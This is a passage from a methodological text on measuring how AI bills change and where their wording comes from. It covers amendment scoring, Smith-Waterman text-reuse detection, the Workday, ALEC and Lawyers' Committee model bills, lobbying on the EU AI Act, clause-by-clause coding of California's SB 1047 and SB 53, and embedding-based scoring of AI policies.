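A diff also shows only the amendments that succeeded. Behrens, Nyhuis and Gschwend addressed this in *Constructive and Destructive Legislative Review*, which covers the state parliament of Baden-Württemberg in Germany. They collected the amendments each party proposed to government bills between 2006 and 2018, including those that failed. With software and some human help, they then worked out how each bill would have read if all of one party's amendments had passed, and compared that version with the original.

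They scored every added or substituted word as +1 and every deleted word as −1, so a negative total meant a party mostly wanted to cut text. After they controlled for factors such as the bill's length and subject, opposition parties scored about 367 points lower than governing parties. The estimate is imprecise, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 720 points. Comparing the official drafts would not have shown the opposition's efforts, because parliament adopted no opposition amendments in those years.

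The same approach could work for AI bills wherever legislatures publish rejected amendments with their sponsors' names. It would show which party tried to remove an audit requirement, even if the requirement survived. But the scores count words added and deleted, so they don't show whether a party supports or opposes regulation. Adding a 40-word exemption for small AI companies would score +40, and striking it would score −40, although striking it makes the bill stricter.

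Even when researchers know who sponsored an edit, they can rarely tell the reason for it from the text. A postponed start date looks the same in a diff whether companies lobbied for the delay or regulators weren't ready.

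## Finding copied text in other bills, model bills and lobbying papers

Comparing drafts of a bill can show that a provision is new to that bill, but lawmakers may have taken it from somewhere else. An extreme example is H.R. 3590, which became the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law. It started as six pages on mortgage subsidies for service members, and the Senate replaced that text with 906 pages on health care. A diff of the two versions would show a total rewrite but not where the new text came from.

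Much of a bill's text can come from other bills, as Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) showed in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*. Sponsors reintroduce bills that died, committees fold small bills into big ones, and legislators adapt *model bills*, which are templates that companies or advocacy groups write for them. A researcher who reads only the drafts of a defense act, for example, could miss that one of its AI provisions had already existed as a separate bill.

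### Local alignment

Edit distance works poorly for finding *text reuse* (passages that appear in more than one document) because it counts every difference between two texts. If a 300-word section on AI audits reappears in a 500-page defense bill, almost the whole defense bill counts as insertions. *Local alignment* instead finds the best matching passages and ignores the text around them. Wilkerson and colleagues used the Smith-Waterman algorithm, developed in 1981 to compare genetic sequences.

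The program compares two sections character by character. In their version, each matching character adds 2 points and each mismatch costs 1. Extra text in one of the sections costs 5 points plus half a point per character. The program fills in a grid like the one for edit distance, using the rule

$$H(i,j)=\max\{\,0,\; H(i-1,j-1)+s,\; E(i,j),\; F(i,j)\,\}$$

where $H(i,j)$ is the best score of any matching stretch that ends at character $i$ of one text and character $j$ of the other, and $s$ is 2 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. $E$ and $F$ are the best scores for stretches that end in extra text in one document or the other. Because of the zero, a score can never be negative, so the program can drop a failed match and start afresh at any point.

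One bill might contain "a deployer shall notify each applicant" and another "a deployer shall promptly notify each applicant". The 38 shared characters score 76 points, and "promptly" with its space subtracts 9.5, for a total of 66.5. That is more than the 42 points for "notify each applicant" alone, so the program reports one match with a gap. An insertion of 58 characters or more would cancel all the points from "a deployer shall", and the program would report only "notify each applicant".

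### Following policy ideas through Congress

Wilkerson and colleagues split every version of every bill from the 111th Congress (2009–2010) into sections. This gave them 119,704 distinct sections and 7.2 billion possible pairs. To save computing time, they aligned only the 1.6 million pairs that shared at least five sequences of ten words.

Many of the matches were boilerplate, such as standard wording for setting up a commission. The researchers wanted shared *policy ideas*, which they defined as provisions that give someone legal authority or impose a legal duty. To find out which scores indicated a shared idea, three people labeled 3,400 matches involving the Affordable Care Act. After a separate program had filtered out most of the boilerplate, a cutoff of 1,046 points caught 97.3 percent of the shared ideas. But only 65 percent of the matches above the cutoff were shared ideas, mostly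 because the filter had missed some boilerplate, so the researchers labeled 2,000 more matches to improve it.

At 2 points per character, a match needs at least 523 identical characters, or roughly 85 words, to score 1,046. This minimum is sensible for finding whole provisions that Congress moved from one bill to another, but a short, one-sentence exemption for AI developers would be too short to qualify by itself.

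Of the health law's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills. Only four of those bills became law on their own. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the 204, even though every Republican in Congress opposed the law. For example, the law's rules on nursing home transparency matched an earlier bill by Republican senator Charles Grassley. A lawmaker's wording in a law is therefore good evidence that they cared about that provision at some point, but not that they supported the law.

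Matches can't prove influence, as Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge. The health law was an unusually easy case because H.R. 3590 had no health care text until late 2009, so earlier bills couldn't have copied from it. Most laws exist as bills for months before they pass, and other sponsors may copy from them meanwhile, so a matching passage in a second bill could be the copy rather than the source. The researchers had better evidence for a provision on break time for breastfeeding workers, because Representative Carolyn Maloney said on her website that it came from the bill she had sponsored.

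State bills need a looser search. In *Text as Policy*, Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) ran local alignment on about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. They considered five shared ten-word sequences too strict a test for bills from 50 legislatures, because a different state name or section number breaks up a sequence. For each bill, they used a search engine to pick the 500 most similar bills, then aligned it with those. Bills by Republicans in different states resembled each other more than bills by Democrats in different states did.

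### Paraphrase and reordering

Local alignment can miss an idea that a drafter has reworded or rearranged. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (Kim, Griggs and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two bills that each tell an official to file a map of a wilderness area with two congressional committees. The bills name the committees in opposite orders and set different deadlines, and one puts the committees in a list.

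To measure how much this matters, the researchers had people label 4,721 pairs of subsections from the 111th Congress. The five labels were identical, almost identical, related (sharing more than half their text, boilerplate aside), partially related (sharing less than half), and unrelated. "Almost identical" is separate because one changed word can change the policy, as when "tax credit" becomes "tax exemption". The labelers agreed well overall, with a kappa of 0.807 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). They had the most trouble with "partially related", and 137 of those 300 pairs needed a third or fourth person to settle the label.

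The researchers used the labels to compare different programs on the same pairs. Local alignment got an F1 score of 37.7 out of 100, which combines the share of right answers a program finds with the share of its answers that are right. RoBERTa, a language model the researchers trained on the labeled pairs, scored 76.8, and 79.9 with extra training on artificial examples. Its weakest category was also "partially related", at 51.9 even with the extra training. This is a problem for tracing AI provisions, since a large bill that borrows one idea from a small one could easily fall into that category.

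The gap between the two methods was much smaller on whole sections that Wilkerson and colleagues had labeled. RoBERTa classified 52.4 percent of the pairs correctly, and local alignment 42.8 percent. Their scores had almost the same correlation with the human labels (58.2 and 57.5 on a scale where 100 is perfect). Local alignment is bad at identifying the relationship between two passages, but it is nearly as good as RoBERTa at ranking pairs by similarity. Its results are also easier to check because it shows the matching words.

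### Three model bills on AI

Pham and colleagues searched their 1,804 AI bills for text from three model bills. Workday, a human resources software company, reportedly wrote the first, which covers automated decisions. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published the second, the Online Civil Rights Act, in December 2023. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) finalized the third in August 2024.

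The researchers split all the texts into sentences and ignored those shorter than ten words. They then scored how closely each sentence of a model bill matched the most similar stretch of an AI bill. The basic formula is

$$\text{similarity}=100\times\left(1-\frac{d}{m+n}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of characters the program has to insert or delete to turn one passage into the other, and $m$ and $n$ are the lengths of the passages. Two 100-character passages can differ in 20 characters each and still score 80. A bill counted as "highly similar" if at least ten sentences of the model bill scored 80 or more.

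| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to mid-April) | Where the similar bills were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress, Illinois, New York, Massachusetts, Washington |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois, California, New York, Washington, Oklahoma, Rhode Island |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas, Utah |

These are at most 25 bills, or about 1.4 percent of the total, which fits the Georgia Tech finding that states rarely copied AI bills from each other. The clearest match was between the Lawyers' Committee's text and the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024. Their sentences appear in almost the same order, except that the federal bill has no equivalent of the model bill's title on data security. The connection was already public, since the Lawyers' Committee had endorsed the federal bill. The ACLU, which co-wrote the study, had endorsed it too.

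Matches with Workday's text fell from five to one, but the numbers are too small to support much of a trend. The 2025 figure covers only three and a half months, and a few sponsors could account for the whole change. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition may partly explain the drop.

Four bills in the 2023 column resemble a text that the Lawyers' Committee didn't publish until December of that year, and three resemble a Workday text that became public only in March 2024. Pham and colleagues note that Workday may have shared its text privately, or that the 2023 bills may have influenced it. The Lawyers' Committee may also have borrowed from earlier bills. The comparison therefore can't show whether these 25 bills were copied from the models.

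### How the threshold decides the result

Suppose six bills share 4, 8, 9, 11, 25 and 60 sentences with a model bill. Three of them count as similar at a threshold of ten sentences, five at a threshold of eight, and one at a threshold of thirty. Ten sentences are half of a 20-sentence model bill but 5 percent of a 200-sentence one. Pham and colleagues wanted one threshold for all three model bills, and chose it partly to be strict enough for the Lawyers' Committee's longer text.

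Pham and colleagues' results differed in a few cases from those of an earlier investigation, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. The news site had obtained Workday's text and found closely matching language in 2024 bills from California, Illinois, Rhode Island, Connecticut, New York and Washington. Connecticut's SB 2 fell short of their threshold, while Oklahoma's HB 3835, which wasn't on The Record's list, exceeded it.

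The evidence of contact is strongest in Connecticut. The bill's sponsor, Senator James Maroney, told The Record that Workday executives had sent him their model bill and that he had considered its ideas. The Record also found key language that matched nearly word for word. Both results can be right, since a bill can borrow a few important sentences but fewer than ten. Maroney was still revising the bill when The Record wrote about it, and Pham and colleagues used the latest version of each bill, so some of Workday's wording may have disappeared by then. They also trimmed bills of more than 5,000 words, which could have removed matching sentences.

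The most controversial sentence in Workday's text limits the rules to AI tools that are the "controlling factor in making a consequential decision". Critics told The Record that an employer could avoid the whole law by saying its hiring software was only one factor, since nobody independent would check. Workday replied that the law should distinguish these tools from ones that only inform a human decision. A legislator who copied only this sentence would reach one of the ten required matches. Under Wilkerson and colleagues' scoring, the disputed wording alone would get roughly 256 points, about a quarter of their cutoff.

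Like edit distance, the similarity score changes little after small edits, so a legislator could make every duty in a model bill optional and the program would still report a close copy. Studies like this are most useful when they publish the matching sentences alongside the counts, as Pham and colleagues did for a few pairs of bills.

A match with Workday's text also doesn't mean Workday lobbied for the bill. The company told The Record it hadn't lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island, yet Pham and colleagues found three similar bills in Illinois, more than in any other state. Legislators may have copied the wording from one another. Maroney ran a working group of legislators from several states, and the sponsor of the Washington bill had talked to a California legislator about hers.

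A bill that resembles none of the three models may still contain text copied from another model. In April 2026 the Communications Workers of America, a labor union, published its *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace*, which lists the "Workday Bills" as bad legislation to be aware of.

### Wording from lobbyists

Companies also propose changes to specific drafts. Meta sent EU governments a 134-page table of proposed changes to the AI Act during the 2023 trilogue, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, got the table through freedom of information requests to the Swedish government. The table had the same four-column layout as the negotiators' document, but its last column contained "Meta's suggestion" instead of the compromise.

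Running local alignment on this table and the final AI Act would produce long, meaningless matches, because three of the columns reprint official drafts. Meta's suggestions probably repeat much of the official wording too. A better test would be to search for words that appear in both Meta's suggestion and the final Act but in none of the three institutions' positions.

Lobbyists also ask for deletions, which leave no new words to match. Google and Microsoft wanted negotiators to drop a requirement that developers of foundation models disclose copyrighted training material. A researcher would have to start from the companies' list of requests and check which of the provisions they opposed were deleted.

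Even a genuine match often has several possible sources. Parliament wanted independent experts to help check foundation models. Microsoft asked for references to independent experts to be removed, and in August 2023 the US government suggested that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. If the final text had weakened this requirement, it might have been impossible to tell from the wording whether Microsoft, the US government or someone else was responsible. Two drafters can also independently write the same short phrase, such as "shall conduct an impact assessment". They are very unlikely to write the same unusual 40-word sentence, so a match that long is good evidence of a connection, though both could have copied it from a third text.

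Dates and records can narrow down the explanations for similar wording. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that the European Commission released under freedom of information rules. In September 2022, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper opposing a proposed amendment that would have classified AI systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. The version of the EU AI Act that Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't include the amendment. Because the documents show the date, the recipients and a specific request, they are much stronger evidence than similar wording alone.

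The case still has a gap, since the officials who received the paper worked for the Commission and the Council, while the text without the amendment was Parliament's. OpenAI met members of Parliament seven times in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, but the public can't use freedom of information requests to find out what they discussed. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for similar changes. The case would be stronger with an email showing that Parliament's negotiators had the paper and a dated draft showing that they removed the amendment soon afterward.

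*Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2023) looked for such connections on a much larger scale. It compared about 49,000 position papers with members' speeches and amendments from 2014 to 2019, matching them by meaning instead of exact wording. For each amendment, a language model wrote a sentence that a lobby group supporting the change might have put in a position paper, and the program searched for papers with a similar message. No list of proven cases of influence exists, so the researchers checked their results against public meetings and retweets between lobby groups and members. Their best method scored 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They stress that a link means only that a member and a group probably hold similar views.

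Campaign groups have made stronger claims about the 2026 changes to the AI Act, part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package of changes to EU digital laws. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the proposals with tech companies' positions article by article. According to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), seven of the eight major changes in that comparison closely matched industry positions. To judge how much this shows about influence, a researcher would also need to know how many of the industry's requests the Commission turned down, and how many of the seven changes national governments or smaller companies had also wanted.

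## Coding duties, exemptions and risks clause by clause

Text matching can suggest where a clause came from, but a reader still has to work out what it requires. To compare the legal content of drafts, researchers split each bill into clauses and *code* them under written rules. Useful rules for an AI bill cover who must do what and under which conditions, who is exempt, and what the penalty is.

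California's SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had a clause on safety incidents, such as the theft of a powerful model. Its coding might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | Developer of a "covered model" |
| Must do what | Report each AI safety incident to the state attorney general |
| Condition | Within 72 hours of learning about it |
| Exemption | Work for the federal government, where the contract conflicts with the duty |
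| Penalty | A fine if the violation causes harm or an imminent threat to public safety; a possible court order in any case |

Covered models were mainly those trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost of over $100 million. Only the first three entries come from the clause itself. The exemption is in a later subsection and the penalties in a separate section, so a coder has to read the whole bill to code one clause.

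### Parsing "shall", "may" and "shall not"

Laws use a few verbs in regular ways, which makes part of this work possible to automate. Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2020), in *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts*, used a parser, which is software that identifies each sentence's subject, verb and object. They then applied rules that sort provisions into four types. The examples here are from SB 1047:

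| Type | Main pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation (a duty) | "Shall", "must" or "will" with an active verb | A developer "shall annually retain a third-party auditor" |
| Constraint | "Shall not" and similar | A developer "shall not use" a model commercially if the risk is unreasonable |
| Permission | "May" or "can" | A data center operator "may impose reasonable requirements on customers" |
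| Entitlement | "Shall" with a passive verb | The auditor "shall be granted access to unredacted materials" |

The rules also cover other ways of phrasing duties and permissions, such as "is required to" for a duty and "is not prohibited from" for a permission. A program that only counts "shall" would count "shall not be expected" as a duty. The parser also records the subject, which distinguishes "the agency shall notify the developer" from "the developer shall notify the agency".

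The researchers tested the rules on more than 150 European Community laws that another political scientist had coded by hand. R-squared was 0.44 for delegations but only 0.06 for constraints. The program found about twice as many delegations as the human coder, probably because the human counted related statements once. The researchers suspect that the hand coding of constraints was subjective. Whatever the reason, the poor result for constraints is a problem for anyone studying AI bills, where bans and limits are often the most contested part. In a separate check on US state laws, the program's coding of delegations matched blind human coding more than 80 percent of the time.

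These rules would misclassify or miss several clauses in SB 1047. An exemption that begins "This section shall not apply" looks like a ban. A company's redaction of its safety plan "may be made only if" it protects certain interests, which looks like a permission but is mostly a limit. Another clause makes contract terms that shift liability to users "void", but it contains none of the verbs the rules are based on. The auditor's right to see documents implies a duty for whoever holds them, but the sentence doesn't name the holder.

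Vannoni and colleagues mainly wanted to measure discretion, or how much freedom a law leaves to the officials who carry it out. They assumed that more provisions leave less freedom. In US state laws from 1900 to 2000, the number of provisions rose by about 15 percent (with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 30 percent) after a state introduced a merit-based civil service, which makes officials harder to fire. Their explanation is that legislators write more detailed instructions when they have less control over officials. An AI bill may therefore get more detailed between drafts because its sponsors have come to trust the agency in charge less, even if they are no more worried about AI.

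They also measured how much power each legislature gave to the state's governor:

$$\text{Delegation}=\frac{D}{M}-\frac{C}{M}\cdot\frac{D}{M}$$

where $D$ is the number of delegations to the governor, $C$ is the number of constraints on the governor, and $M$ is the number of all statements in that session's laws. Governors received more power when one party controlled the governorship and both chambers, as earlier studies with hand-coded laws had found. A researcher could calculate the same score for the agency that enforces an AI bill, and see whether it rises or falls from draft to draft.

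### Codebooks and agreement between coders

Rules about verbs are too crude to classify many clauses. SB 1047 stated that developers "shall consider industry best practices". One coder might record a duty, and another might decide that a company could comply by thinking about best practices and then ignoring them. A *codebook* settles such cases in advance by defining each category and giving examples and rules for borderline clauses.

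To find out whether the codebook works, two people code the same clauses without consulting each other. The simplest measure is the share of clauses on which they agree, but they would agree on some by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share to expect if each coder assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did.

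For example, two coders look for exemptions in 100 clauses. Each finds ten, but only six are the same clauses. They agree on those six and on the 86 that neither marked, so $p_o$ is 0.92, even though they disagree about four of the ten exemptions that each found. The expected agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56, which most researchers would consider too low.

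Coders often meet afterward to settle their differences. This produces better labels, but researchers have to calculate kappa from the labels assigned before the meeting, because only those independent labels show whether the codebook was clear. They should also calculate kappa separately for duties, exemptions and penalties, since a good average can hide poor agreement on the rarest category.

### Checking SB 1047's August amendments

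SB 1047 has twelve published texts, dating from February to September 2024. The best-known changes came in August, before the Assembly passed the bill 48–16. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists 19 of them. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, so it makes sense to check the list against the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

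| Change on Calvin's list | What the passed text contains | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable assurance" becomes "reasonable care" | "Reasonable care" in several duties | Probably looser |
| Fines for developers only after harm or an imminent threat | Matches, except that whistleblower violations can also bring a fine | Looser |
| No new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency sets the rules, with a nine-member board | Looser oversight |
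| Developers record specific tests before release instead of before training | Matches, but a general testing procedure is still due before training | Looser |
| Developers publish their safety plans | Matches, with redactions | Stricter |
| Fines for auditors who knowingly misrepresent facts | Matches in substance, but the penalty clause cites the wrong paragraph | Stricter |

The penalty clause cites paragraph 6 of the audit rules, which requires developers to publish the audit report, instead of paragraph 7, which bans misrepresentations. A coder would catch this mistake only by linking each duty to its penalty. The error probably wouldn't have mattered, because the attorney general could also fine auditors who intentionally broke the other paragraphs.

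Roughly eleven of Calvin's 19 changes loosen duties, penalties or oversight, five tighten them, and three do neither. But one change, the limit on fines, affects almost every duty in the bill.

The change from "assurance" to "care" is the hardest to code. The July version, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), required developers to have a safety plan that "provides reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a dangerous model. The passed text required the plan to describe protections that would fulfill a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing one. This shifted the standard from how confident people can be in the result to how the developer behaves. A company that tested its model thoroughly and still missed a danger would probably have had a better defense under the new wording.

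Calvin presents the change as a clarification, since reasonable care is the most common standard in tort law. Tech Policy Press (2024) lists the change among the major amendments that followed talks with industry. No court interpreted either version, because the bill never became law. A good codebook would therefore have one field for the exact wording and another for the coder's judgment about whether the duty became weaker.

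The new wording came with four factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care. One was how the developer's safety plan compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, so the standard would have depended partly on how careful its competitors were. A coder who looked only at the reasonable care wording would miss a separate clause that still banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, however much care they had taken.

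### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Wiener's next bill on the subject, SB 53, became law in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month, gives its subject as "Artificial intelligence models: large developers". A topic model would probably put the two bills in the same theme, but they impose quite different duties:

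| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one | Write, follow and publish one (developers with over $500 million in annual revenue) |
| Duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care; no release if the risk is unreasonable | No general duty |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
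| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation, ten times SB 53's maximum. But the state can impose fines more easily under SB 53, because it doesn't have to show harm or an imminent threat. It can fine a large developer for failing to publish or follow its safety plan. How much SB 53 requires of a company therefore depends heavily on what the company promises in its own plan.

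### Definitions as a graph

Changing a definition can alter many duties at once. Pham and colleagues suggest drawing a bill's definitions as a graph, with a point for each defined term and an arrow from each term to the others its definition mentions. They then look for *cycles*, where the arrows lead back to the starting point.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law on credit reports and background checks, is a clear example of circular definitions. It defines a "consumer report" as information from a "consumer reporting agency", and defines the agency partly by its purpose of supplying consumer reports. Data brokers have used these definitions to argue that some of the law's requirements don't apply to them. Other circular definitions are easy to fix. In the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, "process" refers to "personal data", which refers to "de-identified data", which refers back to "process".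 Removing "personal data" from the definition of "process" breaks the circle.

Pham and colleagues also count the arrows between definitions, each of which shows that one definition mentions another. In the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, which defines 60 terms, 36 of the other definitions mention "individual". The definition of "sensitive covered data" mentions the most other terms, 18. The definition of "clear and conspicuous" mentions none, which may mean that it is vague. These counts could help with the problem of small edits, because a researcher could read changes to the most-used definitions first. But Pham and colleagues note that a mention isn't always a real dependency.

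In SB 1047, eight of the other 14 definitions mention "covered model". Two of the definitions are also circular, since a covered model can be one that a developer made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, and "fine-tuning" means adjusting a covered model or a derivative of one. This is harmless because the definition of "covered model" also includes models that developers train from scratch, so a reader can start with those.

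More strangely, the definition of "covered model derivative" includes fine-tuned copies of a covered model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it leaves out a copy that someone fine-tuned for $10,000 to remove its safeguards, unless they also combined it with other software. This may be a drafting mistake, since the same cost threshold appears in the definition of a covered model, where it protects small developers. A graph wouldn't show the problem, because its arrows are the same whether the $10 million is a minimum or a maximum.

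### Which risks lead to duties

Coders can also record how a bill frames risk. In SB 1047, the main harms were mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, the victims were the public, the cause was a very powerful model, and the remedy was to make developers take precautions.

A bill's findings and its operative clauses can cover different risks. SB 1047's opening findings mention biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. The operative definition of "critical harm" also includes serious crimes by a model acting with little human supervision. A coder who read only the findings would miss much of the bill's coverage of autonomous AI. The findings also describe AI's potential benefits in medicine and wildfire forecasting, but none of the developers' duties concern either.

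One way to tell whether a passage about risk affects developers' duties is to imagine deleting it. Developers would have the same duties if the findings were deleted, although a court might interpret them differently. Deleting the part of the definition on autonomous crime would leave developers with fewer dangers to test for and guard against. Counting the word "risk" doesn't show which passages affect duties.

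AGORA, Georgetown's archive of AI laws and policies, has separate codes for risks and harms. Its "risk-related concepts" are features that make an AI system more or less risky, such as bias or transparency, and its "harms" are the consequences in the world. Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam found that about twice as many of the archive's 147 documents from Congress addressed risks as harms. The most common risk concepts were security, reliability and safety, in that order. More than half of the security documents dealt with cybersecurity. The most common harms were to health or safety, to rights or liberties, and to infrastructure.

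These labels can suggest more concern about the dangers of AI than the laws contain. Some documents coded "safety" are meant to ensure that military systems can operate autonomously without GPS, which is largely about making them work. The infrastructure category includes assessments of the threat from drone swarms, which may come from a foreign military. One document about rights deals with Chinese AI companies that support detention camps in Xinjiang. To describe how the laws frame risk, a researcher would also need to code who causes each harm and who suffers it.

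AGORA also codes *governance strategies*, the tools a law uses. Besides studies, support and convening, Congress often called for evaluations, though many of these assessed usefulness. One example directs the Coast Guard to report on how uncrewed vessels affect its missions.

Fewer documents mentioned risks or harms than used strategies such as support or convening, and Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam suggest that Congress may be more focused on AI's potential than on its downsides. They may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence because almost any provision has to use some strategy, and it can easily do so without mentioning a risk. A government study may also be a response to a danger, as with a required review of ways to protect against AI-enabled biological attacks.

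### Protect, promote or study

Some researchers code whole bills instead of clauses, which loses detail but lets them compare a bill's content with how legislators voted on it. *Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* started with 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. Two people independently coded the bills that had reached a recorded vote, then met to resolve unclear cases. They counted a bill as consumer protection if it had language about protecting the public from misuse of AI or promoting equal opportunity. They put the rest, many of them about economic development, in a second category.

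Republicans had an estimated 84 percent probability of voting yes on consumer-protection bills, compared with 99.8 percent for Democrats. The gap is plausible, but the coding rule may have distorted its size. The coders looked for protective language in a bill's summary or introduction, so a bill could qualify without imposing any duties. Of the 18 entries they list as consumer protection, two are concurrent resolutions, which are generally not binding. Two others, SB 5092 and SB 5693, are Washington State's operating budgets from 2021 and 2022. Legislators often split by party on budgets for reasons unrelated to AI. Washington has 147 legislators, so the two budgets could account for almost 300 of the 1,710 votes in this group. Rerunning the analysis without the budgets would show how much they affect the gap.

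The study also found weak evidence that states where Democrats controlled the whole government were more likely to pass AI laws. States were less likely to pass one when unemployment or inflation was high, perhaps because legislators didn't want voters to think they were helping to automate jobs. The inflation result is shaky because the researchers used the national rate, which has only one value per year, and had only about six years of data. Srinivas Parinandi, who co-wrote the study, told the Niskanen Center in 2025 that it was already dated because it ended in 2022.

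Putting every other bill into one category also mixes bills that help the AI industry with bills that only commission a study. In *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, Langehennig and Roney (2026) separate the two. They identified 3,124 AI bills among about 1.45 million state bills and used a language model, with human validation, to code each as regulatory, promotional or procedural. Regulatory bills made up 61.7 percent, and about a quarter were procedural, meaning they set up task forces, studies or reports without making substantive policy. The remaining 13 percent or so promoted AI.

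The procedural share is close to the result from Pham and colleagues, whose topic model placed about a quarter of state AI bills in the task-force cluster. The categories aren't identical, but the agreement between such different methods makes the figure more credible.

Coding every version of a bill in this way would show when legislators turned a proposed regulation into a study. If a bill starts with mandatory audits of hiring software and ends with a commission to examine them, its code changes from regulatory to procedural, even though its subject is the same. Detecting smaller reductions in a bill's requirements or penalties would still take clause-by-clause coding, because a bill that keeps the audits but drops the fines would count as regulatory in both drafts.

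## Embeddings and language models as readers of bills

Clause-by-clause coding shows what a bill requires, but it takes people a long time, so researchers have tried automating parts of it with embeddings and language models. Embeddings measure how close two passages are in meaning, and language models can answer questions about the text, such as whether an amendment weakens an audit requirement.

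### How embeddings work

An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more. A neural network produces it after learning from a large amount of text which words occur in similar contexts. Current networks adjust each word's numbers to fit the words around it, so "model" gets different numbers in "AI model" and "model bill".

To compare two passages, researchers usually calculate the *cosine similarity* of their embeddings:

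$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Multiplying every number in a list by the same positive number doesn't change the result.

Dee and Garlick (2025), in *Measuring the Policy Content of Congressional and American State Legislation*, trained an embedding-based classifier on congressional bills that people had sorted into policy areas such as health and defense. Its F1 score was about 90 percent, and the human coders had aimed for 90 percent agreement with each other. It did worst in the areas where the coders had been least consistent. Dee and Garlick then used it on nearly 1.7 million documents from Congress and the state legislatures.

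The classifier uses only titles and short descriptions, so it would give the same label to two drafts that match on both, even if they impose different duties.

### Scoring 91 policies on 31 items

Carvão and colleagues applied embeddings to the full text of AI policies. They chose 91 existing policies as typical examples of five goals: 28 for industrial policy, 20 for safety and security, 19 for national security, 14 for civil and human rights, and 10 for antitrust. They also wrote a rubric for each goal, with 31 items in total. In the safety rubric, testing requirements have a weight of 25 percent and whistleblower protections 10 percent.

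The program splits each policy into chunks of 200 words, each overlapping the next by 50, and calculates an embedding for every chunk and every rubric item. It then finds the chunk that best matches each item. In outline, a policy's score on a goal is

$$S=\sum_j w_j\,\max_c\,\cos(e_c,r_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$, $r_j$ is the item's embedding, and $e_c$ is the embedding of chunk $c$. The researchers report the scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

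Using only the best chunk keeps a short provision from getting lost in a long law. Adding 10,000 words on research grants wouldn't lower a bill's score for safety testing, as it would with word shares. But using only the best chunk also makes the scores insensitive to many amendments. Suppose a bill's best match for the item on outside audits is a clause that requires them, with a similarity of 64, and the next best is a finding that praises them, with 60. If a committee deletes the requirement and keeps the finding, the item's score falls by 4 points. Audits have a weight of 10 percent, so the safety score falls by 0.4 points.

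For 73 of the 91 policies, the highest score was for the goal that the researchers had assigned. This is a fairly easy test, because the researchers had used the same policies to develop the rubrics. The scoring was weakest for the 20 safety policies, which on average scored slightly higher on national security (54.7) than on safety (53.3). The EU AI Act, as expected, scored higher on safety (61.41) than on national security (52.89).

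Carvão and colleagues see the overlap between safety and national security as a real feature of AI policy, since protecting AI systems from hackers serves both goals. They are partly right, but the overlap also comes from the rubrics. Critical infrastructure and cyber defense make up 35 percent of the national security rubric, and cybersecurity makes up 15 percent of the safety rubric. The safety rubric defines its cybersecurity item as "excluding state-sponsored or military cyber threats". Embeddings often handle exclusions badly, so naming these threats may have moved the item closer to the texts it was meant to exclude.

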